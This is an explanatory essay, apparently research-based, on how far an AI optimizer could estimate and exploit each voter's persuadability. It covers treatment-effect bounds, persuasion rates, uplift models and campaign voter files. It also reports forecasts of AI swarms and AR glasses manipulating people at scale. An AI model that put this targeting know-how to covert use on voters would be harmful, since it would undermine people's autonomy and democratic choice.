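# How Much Individual-Level Persuasion an AI Optimizer Can Estimate and Exploit

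## What it means to estimate one person's persuadability

A person's persuadability is how much a message would change what she believes, prefers or does. American political campaigns have tried to estimate it for about two decades. In *You like Ike* (Pazzanese, 2026), two strategists say that campaigns organized their work around precincts until 2004, when George W. Bush's presidential campaign began making predictions about individual voters, wherever they lived. They say Barack Obama's campaign built its organization around such data in 2008. Today vendors sell persuasion scores, which predict how far contact would move each voter's choice. TargetSmart's *What the VoterBase Update Means for 2026 Campaigns* advertises persuasion and turnout models for building contact lists.

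In the 2026 midterm elections, some campaigns also used chatbots to text with voters. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) describes chatbots that exchange texts with thousands of voters in a day, record what those voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Whether a system can learn from these exchanges what would persuade each voter depends on what one person's persuadability consists of.

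### One voter and one phone call

Suppose a campaign may or may not call a voter, Ana, in the week before an election. Y(1) is her vote if the campaign calls her and Y(0) is her vote if it does not, where 1 means a vote for the campaign's candidate and 0 means anything else. Her individual treatment effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). If it is +1, the call wins her vote. If it is −1, the call loses a vote the candidate would otherwise have had. If it is 0, the call makes no difference, either because she would vote for the candidate anyway or because she would not do so even if called.

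The campaign either calls Ana or does not, so it sees only one of the two numbers. This is why EGAP's *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About*, a guide from a network of researchers who run experiments on politics and government, describes individual effects as unknowable, though it allows that researchers can test hypotheses about them or estimate them with a model. Asking Ana for her opinion before and after the call does not solve the problem, because her opinion last week is not her Y(0). Even without the call, a televised debate or an argument with her sister might have changed her mind by election day.

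Here are eight invented voters with both outcomes filled in, which no real campaign could do. The effects are much larger than a real phone call would produce.

| Voter | Age | Vote without the call, Y(0) | Vote with the call, Y(1) | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | under 40 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Ben | under 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | under 40 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dev | under 40 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
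| Ed | 40 or over | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Fay | 40 or over | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gus | 40 or over | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hana | 40 or over | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The average treatment effect is the mean of the last column, which is two votes gained among eight people, or 25 percentage points. A conditional average treatment effect is the same mean within a group who share some measured characteristic. Here it is 50 points for voters under 40 and zero for older voters.

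Heterogeneity is the variation in individual effects, which are shown in the last column of the table. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* expresses it as the variance of those effects, which is zero only if the treatment has the same effect on everyone. Some heterogeneity appears as differences between groups. The guide cites work by Kramon, Brierley and Ofosu in Ghana, where the effect of watching parliamentary debates on vote choice depended on partisanship. But effects can also vary a good deal within a group. The older voters in the table have an average effect of zero, even though the call wins Hana and loses Ed. The younger voters have an average effect of 50 points, but none of them has an individual effect of that size.

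A persuasion score is at best a conditional average of this kind. It may condition on hundreds of characteristics instead of one, which makes the group very small, but it still describes people who resemble Ana in the ways the campaign has measured. It also doesn't show why those people respond. If younger voters respond more, the reason may be that they have heard less about the candidate rather than their age itself.

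### Why randomization gives the average

The average effect equals the mean outcome with the call minus the mean outcome without it. In the table, five of the eight vote for the candidate with the call and three without it, and 5/8 − 3/8 is again 25 points. The two means can come from different groups of voters, whereas a single person's effect requires both outcomes from that person.

Randomization makes the two sets comparable. Suppose the campaign tosses a coin for each voter on its list and calls those who get heads. The voters it calls are then a random sample of the whole list, so their average vote estimates the mean of Y(1). Likewise, the average vote of the others estimates the mean of Y(0). With eight voters, the coin could easily put most of the candidate's supporters on one side, but with many thousands such imbalances become small, and statisticians can calculate their likely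 size. Comparing only the voters under 40 in the same way gives the conditional average for that group, provided the campaign recorded voters' characteristics before the call, since the call might change some of them, such as party identification.

Unless calls are assigned at random, comparing people who were called with people who weren't is misleading. Campaigns tend to call people who seem friendly or whose phone numbers they have, and these people would have voted differently from the rest even without a call. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about studies of AI at work, where staff who adopt an AI tool may do better than their colleagues simply because they were more motivated to begin with.

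An uplift model learns from such an experiment to predict how much a contact changes each person's outcome. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that "uplift" implies an improvement, whereas a treatment effect can be zero or negative. The negative cases matter to a campaign because it would do better not to contact Ed.

### Assignment and contact

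Because some people don't pick up when a campaign calls, experimenters report both the effect of trying to call someone and the effect of reaching them. The two can differ greatly.

Suppose a campaign randomly assigns 1,000 voters to receive a call and another 1,000 to receive none. In the first group, 400 people answer, a contact rate of 40%. On election day, 500 people in the first group vote for the candidate, against 480 in the second. The intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being assigned a call whether or not it is answered, is 20 votes per 1,000, or 2 points. Assume that unanswered calls change no votes. The 20 extra votes must then have come from the 400 people who answered, so the effect among those contacted is 20 out of 400, or 5 points. This equals the intention-to-treat effect divided by the contact rate of 0.4.

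EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* explains this division and the assumption behind it, which statisticians call the exclusion restriction. A persuasive voicemail would violate that assumption, because people who never picked up would still have received some of the message. Comparing the 400 who answered with everyone who did not get a call would be unsound, because people who answer their phones differ from people who don't. A better method is to call the comparison group too, about something else. In an experiment by Gerber and colleagues that EGAP describes, one group received an automated call urging them to vote and another received one urging them to recycle, so the researchers could compare the people who answered in each group.

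Dividing by the contact rate also magnifies the uncertainty. If the 2-point estimate has a standard error of 1 point, the 5-point estimate has one of about 2.5. The 5-point estimate also doesn't measure how the 600 people who did not answer would have reacted to the conversation. The 2-point estimate is the one that matters for a campaign's budget, but the 5-point estimate is fairer to compare with a laboratory study, in which every participant reads the message.

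### Knowing a mind and changing it

Sara Fagen, who worked on Bush's 2004 campaign, recalls in Pazzanese's report that the campaign's algorithm could "pinpoint who would be a supporter, who would need to be persuaded". Predicting who would need to be persuaded is much harder than predicting who would be a supporter.

Nickerson and Rogers (2014), in *Political Campaigns and Big Data*, distinguish support scores from responsiveness scores. Nickerson had directed experiments for Obama's 2012 campaign, so he knew the practice firsthand. A support score is the predicted probability that a voter already favours the candidate. To produce it, a campaign asks a sample of voters whom they prefer and fits a model that predicts the answers of everyone else on the voter file. The sample contains the answers the model must learn to predict, and the campaign can check the model by asking more people. A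 responsiveness score is a prediction of how a citizen will react to being contacted. The data don't contain the effect of contact on any individual, so the campaign has to run a randomized experiment and look for groups in which the average effect was larger. Nickerson and Rogers write that it is generally difficult to predict which people will respond most to a particular communication in a particular election.

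Middling support scores are often mistaken for a sign of persuadability. A score of 50 means that about half of the people with that score prefer the candidate. As Nickerson and Rogers point out, these people may hold strong preferences that the model cannot predict. A list of people who score 50 could consist entirely of committed partisans from both sides who live in the same kind of suburb.

Writing a better message for everyone is a different task from estimating one person's persuadability, and it requires no knowledge of individuals. If one advertisement moves voters by 2 points on average and another by 3, a campaign needs only those two averages to see that it gains a point by running the second. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) note that campaigns have increasingly run their own randomized experiments over the past decade. AI systems can improve in this way too. *Persuasion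 with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, describes an experiment that compared eight rhetorical strategies for a chatbot and found that instructing it to use facts and evidence was the most effective. An AI could therefore become much more persuasive than any human campaigner without any information about how Ana differs from Ben. It could also have detailed information about Ana's opinions, from months of chat, without being able to predict what would change them.

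### Whom to contact and what to say

Knowledge of individual differences has two uses. Targeting is choosing whom to contact, and tailoring is choosing or writing a message to suit its recipient. Most AI studies call tailoring "personalization", which *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (Teeny and Matz, 2026) defines as fitting the content of a message to one person's preferences, needs and motivations. In ordinary use, "microtargeting" covers both targeting and tailoring, which causes some confusion because the two depend on different facts about voters.

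Suppose a campaign has two messages and equal numbers of younger and older voters to persuade. The economy message moves younger voters by 6 points and older voters by 1, while the health care message moves them by 4 and 0. Targeting helps because the two groups respond so differently. If the campaign can afford to reach only half of the voters, sending the economy message to the younger ones gains 6 points per contact, compared with 3.5 if it chooses voters at random. Tailoring the message to each group adds nothing, because the economy message works better for both.

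If the economy message instead moves the young by 3 points and the old by 1, and the health message does the reverse, sending either one to everybody yields an average of 2 points, while matching message to group yields 3. Once the campaign has tailored its messages this way, targeting adds nothing, because everyone responds equally. So targeting requires that some people respond more than others, while tailoring requires that different messages work best for different people. People can differ greatly in how much they respond even when the same message works best for all of them.

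### Optimizers and the puzzle

An optimizer here is a system that chooses recipients and messages to maximize a measured change. A campaign office with a spreadsheet can be one, but an AI optimizer could write far more messages and revise them much faster. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) foresees groups of AI agents that run millions of small A/B tests (experiments that show two versions of a message to different people) and spread the winning versions at machine speed. Each test compares averages across groups, so even a million of them would not measure how persuadable one person is.

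An optimizer can maximize only what someone records, and that is often a proxy outcome, an easily measured response that stands in for the change in belief or vote. The agents that Schroeder and colleagues describe would learn largely from engagement on social media. Shapira (2025), in *Using AI?*, imagines an interpreter that translates a speech into each listener's own moral terms and checks which framing raises that listener's heart rate. A faster heart rate might mean that the listener is being persuaded, but it might equally mean that she is annoyed.

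Many forecasts nonetheless assume that AI will persuade by modelling individuals. Fagen expects that in some presidential election after 2028, a campaign will press a button and 20 million people will receive 20 million different campaigns. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, warns that AI glasses could adapt their influence to each wearer, through simulated salespeople who draw out a customer's reservations and try to overcome them. According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a model that understands a user's values and vulnerabilities "knows exactly which arguments are most convincing".

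The evidence so far does not fit this well. Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* drew on 49 field experiments and found that such contact had minimal persuasive effects. Schroeder and colleagues themselves mention that Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, though they attribute part of this to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI would remove. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on tailoring by AI as mixed, with gains of about 3 percentage points in some studies and small or null effects in others. Even Teeny, who expects much of the technology, considers it more useful for now for targeting advertisements than for personalizing messages, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026). Campaigns still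 buy scores. Greenwood (2026) observes in *Why You Should Do Away With Fancy Models*, published in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, that local campaigns get a new set of targeting models every cycle, and that problems start when they put these ahead of hard signals.

The buyers and the forecasters could still be right. A campaign would find an average effect near zero if its calls moved nobody, and then no score could help it. But it would find the same average if the calls won some voters, like Hana, and lost as many others, like Ed. A campaign that could tell these voters apart in advance, and call only those like Hana, would have a powerful tool, but the average from its experiment would not show that.

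## Which individual effects data can reveal

A campaign would need some knowledge of individual effects to distinguish a call that moves nobody from one that wins some voters and loses as many others. But nobody can observe both how a voter votes after getting the call and how the same voter would have voted without it. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) named this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

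Holland stressed the word "observe" because people often know an effect without observing it. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on is confident that the switch did it, since she assumes the room would otherwise have stayed dark. When a child spends a year on a new arithmetic course, nobody will ever see her score under the old one, and it is much harder to assume what it would have been. Holland described two ways of coping with this problem. A scientist may assume that equipment responds today as it did yesterday, or that two specimens are interchangeable, and let one observation stand in for another. A statistician estimates an average over a population instead of the effect in a single case. Holland warned that if effects vary a great deal, even a careful estimate of that average may be irrelevant to any particular person.

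A campaign might settle for knowing how many people a message wins and how many it loses, which is less than knowing the message's effect on Ana but more than knowing its average effect.

### Four types of voter

When the outcome is a yes-or-no vote, every voter belongs to one of four types.

| Type | Vote without the message | Vote with the message | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
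| Never yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persuaded | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Repelled | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Among the eight invented voters, Ana, Dev and Hana are persuaded and Ed is repelled. The call makes no difference to the other four.

An experiment doesn't sort people this way. A voter who received the message and voted yes could be an always-yes or a persuaded voter, and one who received nothing and voted yes could be an always-yes or a repelled voter. Take 46% support in the control group and 48% in the treated group, the percentages from an experiment by Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, and treat them as exact, leaving sampling error aside. They give two equations:

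always yes + repelled = 46

always yes + persuaded = 48

The four shares must also add up to 100. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so many different electorates fit the same result. Here are three of them, in percentages of all voters.

| | Nobody repelled | Some repelled | As many repelled as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 46 | 36 | 0 |
| Never yes | 52 | 42 | 6 |
| Persuaded | 2 | 12 | 48 |
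| Repelled | 0 | 10 | 46 |
| Support without the message | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Support with the message | 48 | 48 | 48 |

The message changes few votes in the left-hand electorate but 94 in every 100 in the right-hand one. An experiment of this kind could not distinguish the two electorates, even if it enrolled every voter in the country.

### The bounds

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the persuaded share is exactly 2 points larger than the repelled share. The repelled share cannot fall below zero, so the persuaded share is at least 2%. Every persuaded voter says yes with the message and no without it. Since 48% of voters say yes with it and 54% say no without it, the persuaded share is at most 48%. The persuaded share therefore lies from 2% to 48%, and the repelled share, always 2 points lower, from 0% to 46%.

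Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. If p₀ is support without the message and p₁ is support with it, the general form is:

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ persuaded share ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ repelled share ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

The bounds are sharp, meaning that for every value inside them, some possible electorate would produce that value and the same two percentages. No analysis of those percentages alone could therefore narrow the range. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the extreme case from website testing. If half of users click when shown the old page and half click when shown the new one, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have caused half of the users to click and stopped the other half from clicking.

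The range of possible values for the share of people persuaded is widest when the population is evenly split, as electorates often are, and narrower when the outcome is rare. If 1% of people donate without an appeal and 3% donate with one, the appeal persuades between 2% and 3% of people and puts off at most 1%. The range narrows to a single value only if everyone in one of the two groups, with or without the appeal, behaves alike, which Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call "a most unusual state of affairs".

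### The persuasion rate

A 2-point effect represents a larger share of the people left to persuade when almost everyone already agrees. A message that raises support from 96% to 98% persuades half of the people who did not already agree, while one that raises it from 46% to 48% persuades only one in 27. The persuasion rate accounts for this by leaving out people who would have said yes anyway. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2019) defines it as the share of people who take the action with the message, among those who would not take it without the message. Economists first used a measure of this kind to study whether Fox News won votes for Republicans.

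In the example, 54% of voters would say no without the message. The persuasion rate is the persuaded share divided by 54%, so it could be anywhere from 2/54 to 48/54, or about 4% to 89%.

A campaign might instead ask what share of its supporters would not have supported it without the message. Jun and Lee (2026), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, call this the backward persuasion rate. Its denominator is the 48% who say yes with the message, so the rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 100%. The same experiment is consistent with a vendor's claim that the message created all of the candidate's support and with a critic's claim that it created almost none.

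### Assuming that nobody is repelled

Most published persuasion rates are single numbers because researchers usually assume that there is no backlash, meaning that the message never moves anyone the wrong way. Under this assumption, each quantity takes the lowest value in its range, so the persuaded share is 2%, the repelled share is zero and the persuasion rate is about 4%. The standard formula divides the average effect by the share who would otherwise say no. Without the assumption, it gives only a lower bound on the persuasion rate.

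Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, consider the assumption plausible for persuasion because persuasive messages push in a known direction, though they add that forceful or manipulative ones may provoke resistance. But that direction is the one the sender intends, and a listener who dislikes the sender may move the other way. The assumption is much easier to accept for a note that tells supporters where to vote than for a partisan attack that a stranger reads to people of every political view.

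Whether it is plausible to rule out backlash also depends on how the researcher defines the outcome. Jun and Lee (2026), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, reanalysed a study of 56 televised debates in seven countries that compared people surveyed before a debate with people surveyed after it. The outcome was whether the voting intention a person stated in the survey matched her eventual vote. Backlash would mean that a debate confused someone who had already made up her mind, which Jun and Lee find implausible. They estimate that the debates had a persuasion rate of about 3% at most. They contrast this with a study of access to a 1989 Brazilian debate that many thought was biased towards the right-wing candidate, Collor. If access to the debate moved someone from the left-wing candidate, Lula, to Collor, her vote no longer matched her earlier intention,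 so successful persuasion would have counted as backlash.

An experiment can refute the no-backlash assumption but can't confirm it. If support falls in the treated group, the message must have repelled someone. If support rises, the message may still have repelled some voters, but fewer than it persuaded. A campaign can instead make a weaker assumption about backlash. If it assumes that the message repels at most 5% of voters, then the message persuades at most 7%, and the persuasion rate is at most 13%.

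Even without backlash, the persuasion rate remains uncertain when some people never receive the message. Suppose the 46% and 48% come from a phone experiment in which 40% of the treated group answered, half of those voted yes, and unanswered calls changed no votes. The persuasion rate is about 9% among people who answered, but it could be anywhere from 4% to 63% for the whole list. The range is wide because 32% of the list didn't answer and voted no, and nobody knows how many of them a conversation would have persuaded.

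### How measured characteristics narrow the range

Kallus applies the bounds separately to each group of people with the same measured characteristics, then averages the results across groups. Suppose half of the voters are registered with the candidate's party and half with the other, and the experiment finds the following percentages.

| Registration | Support without the message | Support with it | Persuaded | Repelled |
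|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's party | 86 | 90 | 4 to 14 | 0 to 10 |
| Other party | 6 | 6 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 6 |
| All voters | 46 | 48 | 2 to 10 | 0 to 8 |

The overall percentages are the same as before, but the highest possible persuaded share has dropped from 48% to 10%, and the highest possible persuasion rate from 89% to about 19%. Party registration lowers these maximums mainly because it predicts votes. When 86% of a group would say yes anyway, at most 14% of it is open to persuasion. A good support score therefore helps limit estimates of how many people could respond to a call, even though it doesn't predict which people will.

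Dividing voters into groups raises the lower limit only if the groups respond in opposite directions. Suppose the campaign divides the same electorate into equal halves by age instead, and finds that the message raises support from 40% to 52% among younger voters and lowers it from 52% to 44% among older ones. The message must have persuaded at least 12% of younger voters, or 6% of the electorate, and repelled at least 8% of older voters, or 4% of the electorate. The no-backlash assumption is therefore false, even though overall support rises by 2 points.

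With hundreds of characteristics, an analyst can't make a separate table for every combination and has to rely on a statistical model. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (Ji, Lei and Spector, 2023) shows how to turn any model's predictions into bounds that remain valid in a randomized experiment even if the model is badly wrong. A bad model only makes the bounds wider than necessary. In three empirical applications, the method consistently narrowed the estimated bounds. By narrowing these bounds, a better AI model would provide real knowledge about individuals. If it could predict with certainty how each person would vote without the message, the upper and lower bounds would meet.

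Measuring outcomes on a finer scale can also reveal more about individual effects. *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (Kaji and Cao, 2025) extends the bounds to outcomes such as income or hours of work. Suppose voters rate a candidate from 0 to 100, and 30% of the control group give 20 or less, compared with 22% of the treated group. Then the message must have raised the ratings of at least 8% of people. If 25% of the control group but only 19% of the treated group give more than 80, the message must also have lowered the ratings of at least 6%. The average rating might not have changed. Kaji and Cao applied their method to a Connecticut welfare reform and found that appreciable shares of workers had increased their hours and others had cut them.

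### Variation that the groups do not show

Researchers often look for heterogeneity by checking whether the average effect differs between groups. This can miss most of it. The variance of individual effects is the sum of two parts:

variance of individual effects = variance of the conditional averages + average variance within groups

An experiment can identify how much the average effect varies between people with different measured characteristics. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) describes the variation that those characteristics leave unexplained as "inherently unidentifiable", because it depends on how people's outcomes with treatment correlate with their outcomes without it. The variance of the average effects is therefore only a lower bound on the total variance of individual effects.

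The eight invented voters show how low that bound can be. Their individual effects have a variance of 0.4375. The averages for the two age groups, 50 points and zero, have a variance of 0.0625, one seventh of the total. The rest comes from differences within the groups, such as the one between Hana and Ed, which real data would not show.

Ji and colleagues show that the lower bound is somewhat higher than the variance of the conditional averages alone. If every group has an average effect of 2 percentage points on a yes-or-no vote, the conditional averages do not vary, but the individual effects must, because each voter either changes their vote completely or not at all. With the 46% and 48% from the example, the variance of individual effects could be as low as 0.02 or as high as 0.94. So a study that finds similar effects in every group it examines shows that those characteristics do not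 predict who responds, but not that everyone responds alike.

### Before and after

An AI system that talks to the same people for months would seem to have a way round all this, since it could record what a user thinks before a message and again afterwards. Suppose a user rates a candidate at 40 on Monday, reads an argument on Tuesday and gives a rating of 55 on Wednesday. The change of 15 points is the sum of two things:

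change = effect of the argument + change that would have happened anyway

A user's answers before and after an argument show only the sum of the argument's effect and the change that would have happened without it. That other change can come from outside events, such as a debate, or from chance, since the user might have been in a bad mood when first asked on Monday. An optimizer that looks for its most persuadable users by picking those who moved furthest will therefore select many people whose first answer was unusually low by chance and who would have drifted back up without any argument.

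Ishimaru (2026) notes in *Estimating Treatment Effects in Panel Data Without Parallel Trends* that a before-and-after difference measures an average effect if outcomes would have been stable without the treatment. This condition is more plausible for a light bulb than for a voter in the last week of a campaign. When it fails, researchers add a comparison group. If users who saw an argument rose by 15 points on average and similar users who saw none rose by 5, the argument added 10 points on average, provided that both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. For a single user who rose by 15 points, the effect is 15 minus the change she would have had without the argument, and the comparison group shows only the average change among other people.

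Measuring people more often doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Shape-Preserving Treatment Effects for Functional Outcomes*, Chabassier, Olivier and colleagues (2026) studied outcomes that connected devices record daily, such as body weight during treatment with a weight-loss drug. They proved that these records identify the difference between a typical treated curve and a typical untreated one, but not the typical shape of patients' individual effects. Similarly, a long record of Ana's opinions improves the prediction of what she would think without a message, but each day's opinion is still observed either with the message or without it, not both.

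### Experimenting on one person

The system could also randomize within one person, presenting an argument on some days and withholding it on others. This is Holland's scientific solution, and it requires two conditions that a light switch, for example, satisfies well enough. The response must not depend on when the exposure happens (temporal stability), and one exposure must not affect the next measurement (causal transience).

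Persuasion that works breaks the second condition. Imagine that a chatbot gives Ana an argument every second day for ten days, starting on day 2, and asks for her voting intention every evening. She says no on day 1, but the argument on day 2 convinces her permanently, and she says yes every evening from then on. She therefore says yes on all five days with an argument and on four of the five days without one. The apparent effect is 20 percentage points, although the argument changed her mind completely. Over a hundred days, the apparent effect would be only 2 points. Someone who was convinced by each argument but forgot it by the next evening would show an effect of 100 points, so the method would rank Ana far below a person whose vote the argument would probably not change at all.

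Drug trials that switch patients between treatments leave time for the first drug to wear off, but campaigns want the effects of their messages to last. Within-person experiments are therefore better suited to responses that start afresh each time, such as opening an email. An optimizer can learn quite reliably which subject lines get Ana to open her email, but this is a proxy outcome that may have little to do with her vote.

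A system could partly get around this problem by taking fifty unrelated questions, arguing with Ana about a random selection of them, and asking her view on each question once. If an argument about parking charges doesn't affect her view on school uniforms, then comparing her answers on the questions it argued about with her answers on the rest estimates its average effect on her across those questions. This is Holland's statistical solution applied to a population of questions instead of people, and it has the same weakness, because it gives only an average. That average would reveal something about her vote only if people who are easily persuaded on issues like parking are also easily persuaded about presidential candidates.

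### Why targeting needs only conditional averages

None of this prevents a campaign from choosing well whom to contact. Take any rule that decides from measured characteristics whether to call someone. The votes it can expect are:

votes under the rule = votes if it called nobody + the sum of the conditional average effects of the people it calls

The mixture of types does not appear in this equation. A randomized experiment identifies both terms on the right, so it identifies the expected result of every such rule. Dawid and Senn conclude that a doctor who can treat everyone should treat each patient whose conditional average effect is positive, and that if there are too few doses, the patients with the largest conditional averages should come first. Any other rule that uses the same information will produce no more recoveries, and usually fewer. In their example, 49% of a group of similar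 patients recover with treatment and 21% without it. The treatment could harm anywhere from none to 21% of them, but treating the whole group gives 49% recoveries regardless, and no rule could do better with that information.

A campaign can estimate how well a rule for choosing which voters to call would work without understanding the rule. Suppose a coin flip decided which voters got a call in an earlier experiment, and an AI system now proposes a complicated rule. For about half of the voters, the coin flip matched the rule's recommendation. Because chance selected these voters, their average vote estimates the support the campaign would have if it followed the rule for everyone. The estimate applies to the next election only if the voters and messages are similar enough, and it leaves out any influence that voters have on one another.

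A campaign can't use the types to decide whom to call unless it can tell them apart. Calling Ed loses a vote, but a campaign that knows only that he and Hana are both over 40 is as likely to call one as the other, and on average it gains nothing from calling people like them. To do better, it would have to know something that distinguishes the two, perhaps that Ed has complained about phone calls before. That fact is then a measured characteristic, and the conditional averages for people who have complained and people who haven't will differ.

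Scott Mueller and the computer scientist Judea Pearl object that decisions should consider the probabilities of benefit and harm. In their invented example of a drug for a deadly disease, an experiment shows that 49% of men survive with the drug and 21% without it, which is compatible with no harm at all. Adding records of what men choose for themselves then shows that the drug would kill 21% of them. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reply that the records help because they add a characteristic, what each man would choose. The drug raises survival by 70 points among men who would take it and lowers survival by 70 points among men who would refuse it. These are ordinary conditional averages, and acting on them by letting each man follow his own preference would raise survival from 49% to 70%. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, with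 the same data, the two kinds of analysis always agree on whether the data show harm. Campaigns could apply the same method by asking voters, before the experiment, whether they would like to hear from the candidate.

The two approaches differ for someone who gives harm extra weight. Suppose a call persuades 12% of a group and repels 10%. A campaign that wants votes should call them, because it gains 2 votes per hundred people. Under a rule that counts each repelled voter twice, the campaign would not call them and would forgo those votes. For the same reason, *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) concludes that when the outcome is death, policies built on the types will in general lead to more deaths. A regulator might still reasonably care how many people a message turns against their earlier choice, but an experiment could only narrow that number to a range.

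### What a better-informed optimizer could gain

If an optimizer knew every voter's type, it would contact only the persuaded. Support would then be 46% plus the persuaded share, which could be anywhere from 48% to 94%. Since contacting everybody already gives 48%, perfect knowledge could add anywhere from 0 to 46 points, and the experiment can't narrow that range.

Kallus derives the general version of this range. Even the best rule based on measured characteristics may make the wrong choice for some people. The lowest possible share is always zero. The highest is an average over the groups, where each group contributes the smallest of four numbers: the shares saying yes and saying no, with the message and without it. For the electorate divided by party registration, the contributions are 10% and 6%, and the average is 8%. So in this polarized electorate, where party predicts most votes,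 even a perfectly informed optimizer could add at most 8 points to what this message achieves. The limit would be much higher on an obscure question that splits people unpredictably, and it could also differ for another message.

Most campaigns can't contact everybody, which makes it more valuable to know each voter's type. If a campaign can call only 10% of voters and picks them at random, it gains 0.2 points. If it knew everyone's type, it would gain at least 2 points, even in the electorate where the message repels nobody, and possibly 10. Forecasters who expect a lot from individual prediction are therefore right that the gain could be large.

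It is uncertain whether anyone could exploit the variation in effects within groups. Dawid and Senn doubt that a person's outcomes with and without treatment are both fixed before the decision to treat her, except in a fully deterministic world. How Ana would vote without a call may depend on a conversation she has not yet had, in which case no record of her past could reveal it. Some of the variation within groups would then be chance, which no optimizer could exploit, and experiments don't show how much.

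Randomized experiments can show how much a new source of information improves targeting. A company that believes it can use months of chats to identify persuadable people can randomize a message and build one targeting rule that uses the chats and another that doesn't. It can then compare how many votes each rule would win from the same number of contacts.

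## How campaigns build and check persuasion scores

A campaign builds persuasion scores by running an experiment on a small part of the electorate and using a statistical model to extend the result to everyone else. The process has six steps.

1. The campaign assembles a voter file, a database with a row for each registered voter and a column for each thing it knows about them.
2. It draws a sample from the file and chooses at random which of these people to contact.
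3. A few days later it surveys people in both groups.
4. An analyst fits an uplift model, which estimates how the effect of contact varies with the columns of the file.
5. The model gives every voter on the file a score, including the great majority who took no part in the experiment.
6. The campaign sorts the file by score, removes people who are unlikely to vote, and gives the top of the list to its callers and canvassers.

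The fifth step can use only information that the campaign has for everybody. A survey answer might predict very well who responds to a call, but the campaign couldn't use it to score someone who never took the survey.

### What a voter file contains

A campaign's voter file starts with the official list of registered voters that nearly every US state keeps. According to Nickerson and Rogers in *Political Campaigns and Big Data*, the list usually gives each voter's address, date of birth and gender, and shows which past elections they voted in, though never whom they voted for. Some states also record party registration or race. Analysts add census averages for the neighbourhood and past election results for the precinct.

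Phone numbers are the most important data campaigns buy from commercial firms. Many states ask for a number only when someone first registers, so the one on the official list can be 20 years old. Data on magazine subscriptions or car purchases cost more and cover few people, and most consumer data add nothing to a prediction once the analyst knows someone's past behavior. Much of the best information comes from people who donate, volunteer, talk to a canvasser or open the campaign's emails. This makes the file lopsided, because a campaign can't see who does these things for its opponent. Nickerson and Rogers report that, on a support scale from 0 to 100, typically two to three times as many voters score 99 or 100 as score 0 or 1.

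Hersh (2015), in *Hacking the Electorate*, argues that most of what campaigns know about voters comes from public records, which vary by state. In some states, these records clearly indicate a voter's party or race. But the chapter *Voters Perceived in Social Networks and Consumer Files* concludes that they do not correlate well with persuadability anywhere, so campaigns often miss persuadable voters and prefer to mobilize people who already agree with them. If this is right, a better algorithm would gain little from the same records, because it cannot find differences that the data do not reflect.

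### Calling the middle of the list

MIT Technology Review's *How Obama Wrangled Data to Win His Second Term* (2012) describes persuasion experiments that undermined campaigns' earlier general assumption that people with middling support scores were the most persuadable. In 2006 EMILY's List, a group that supports Democratic women, sent mail on behalf of Democratic candidates for governor. The mail barely moved people in the middle of the partisan scale and had a far greater effect on mild Republicans. In July 2012 Barack Obama's campaign tested messages about equal pay and women's health, and the most responsive voters had support scores of only 20 to 40.

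These practitioners' summaries have no margins of error, and they don't justify a new rule that campaigns should call mild opponents. Daniel Porter directed statistical modelling for Obama's 2012 campaign and then co-founded the analytics firm BlueLabs. In an interview for Scientific American's *How Hillary's Campaign Is (Almost Certainly) Using Big Data* (2016), he said that independents had not been especially persuadable in 2012, while many voters affiliated with a party had been. BlueLabs later found that this did not always hold, and Porter concluded that which voters are persuadable varies widely with the campaign, message, medium and timing. If so, a persuasion score would need a new experiment whenever one of these changed.

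### From an experiment to a score

Experimental data don't include anyone's individual effect, so an analyst can't train an ordinary model to predict it directly. Uplift methods address this problem in different ways. Several are meta-learners, which are procedures for estimating effects with ordinary prediction models.

The simplest recipe uses two models. One predicts support among the people the campaign called, and the other predicts support among the people it did not call. To score Ana, the analyst enters her details into both and subtracts:

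score = predicted support if called − predicted support if not called

If the predictions are 48% and 46%, Ana's score is 2 points. This method is weak because the analyst fits each model to predict support, which varies widely between voters, while the call's effect is small. If the first prediction is 3 points too high and the second is 2 points too low, Ana's score comes out at 7 instead of 2. In a common variant, the analyst fits one model to everybody, with the call as an extra column, and predicts Ana's support with that column switched on and then off. The errors are then more likely to cancel. But some software drops weak predictors, and if it drops the call, everyone's score is zero.

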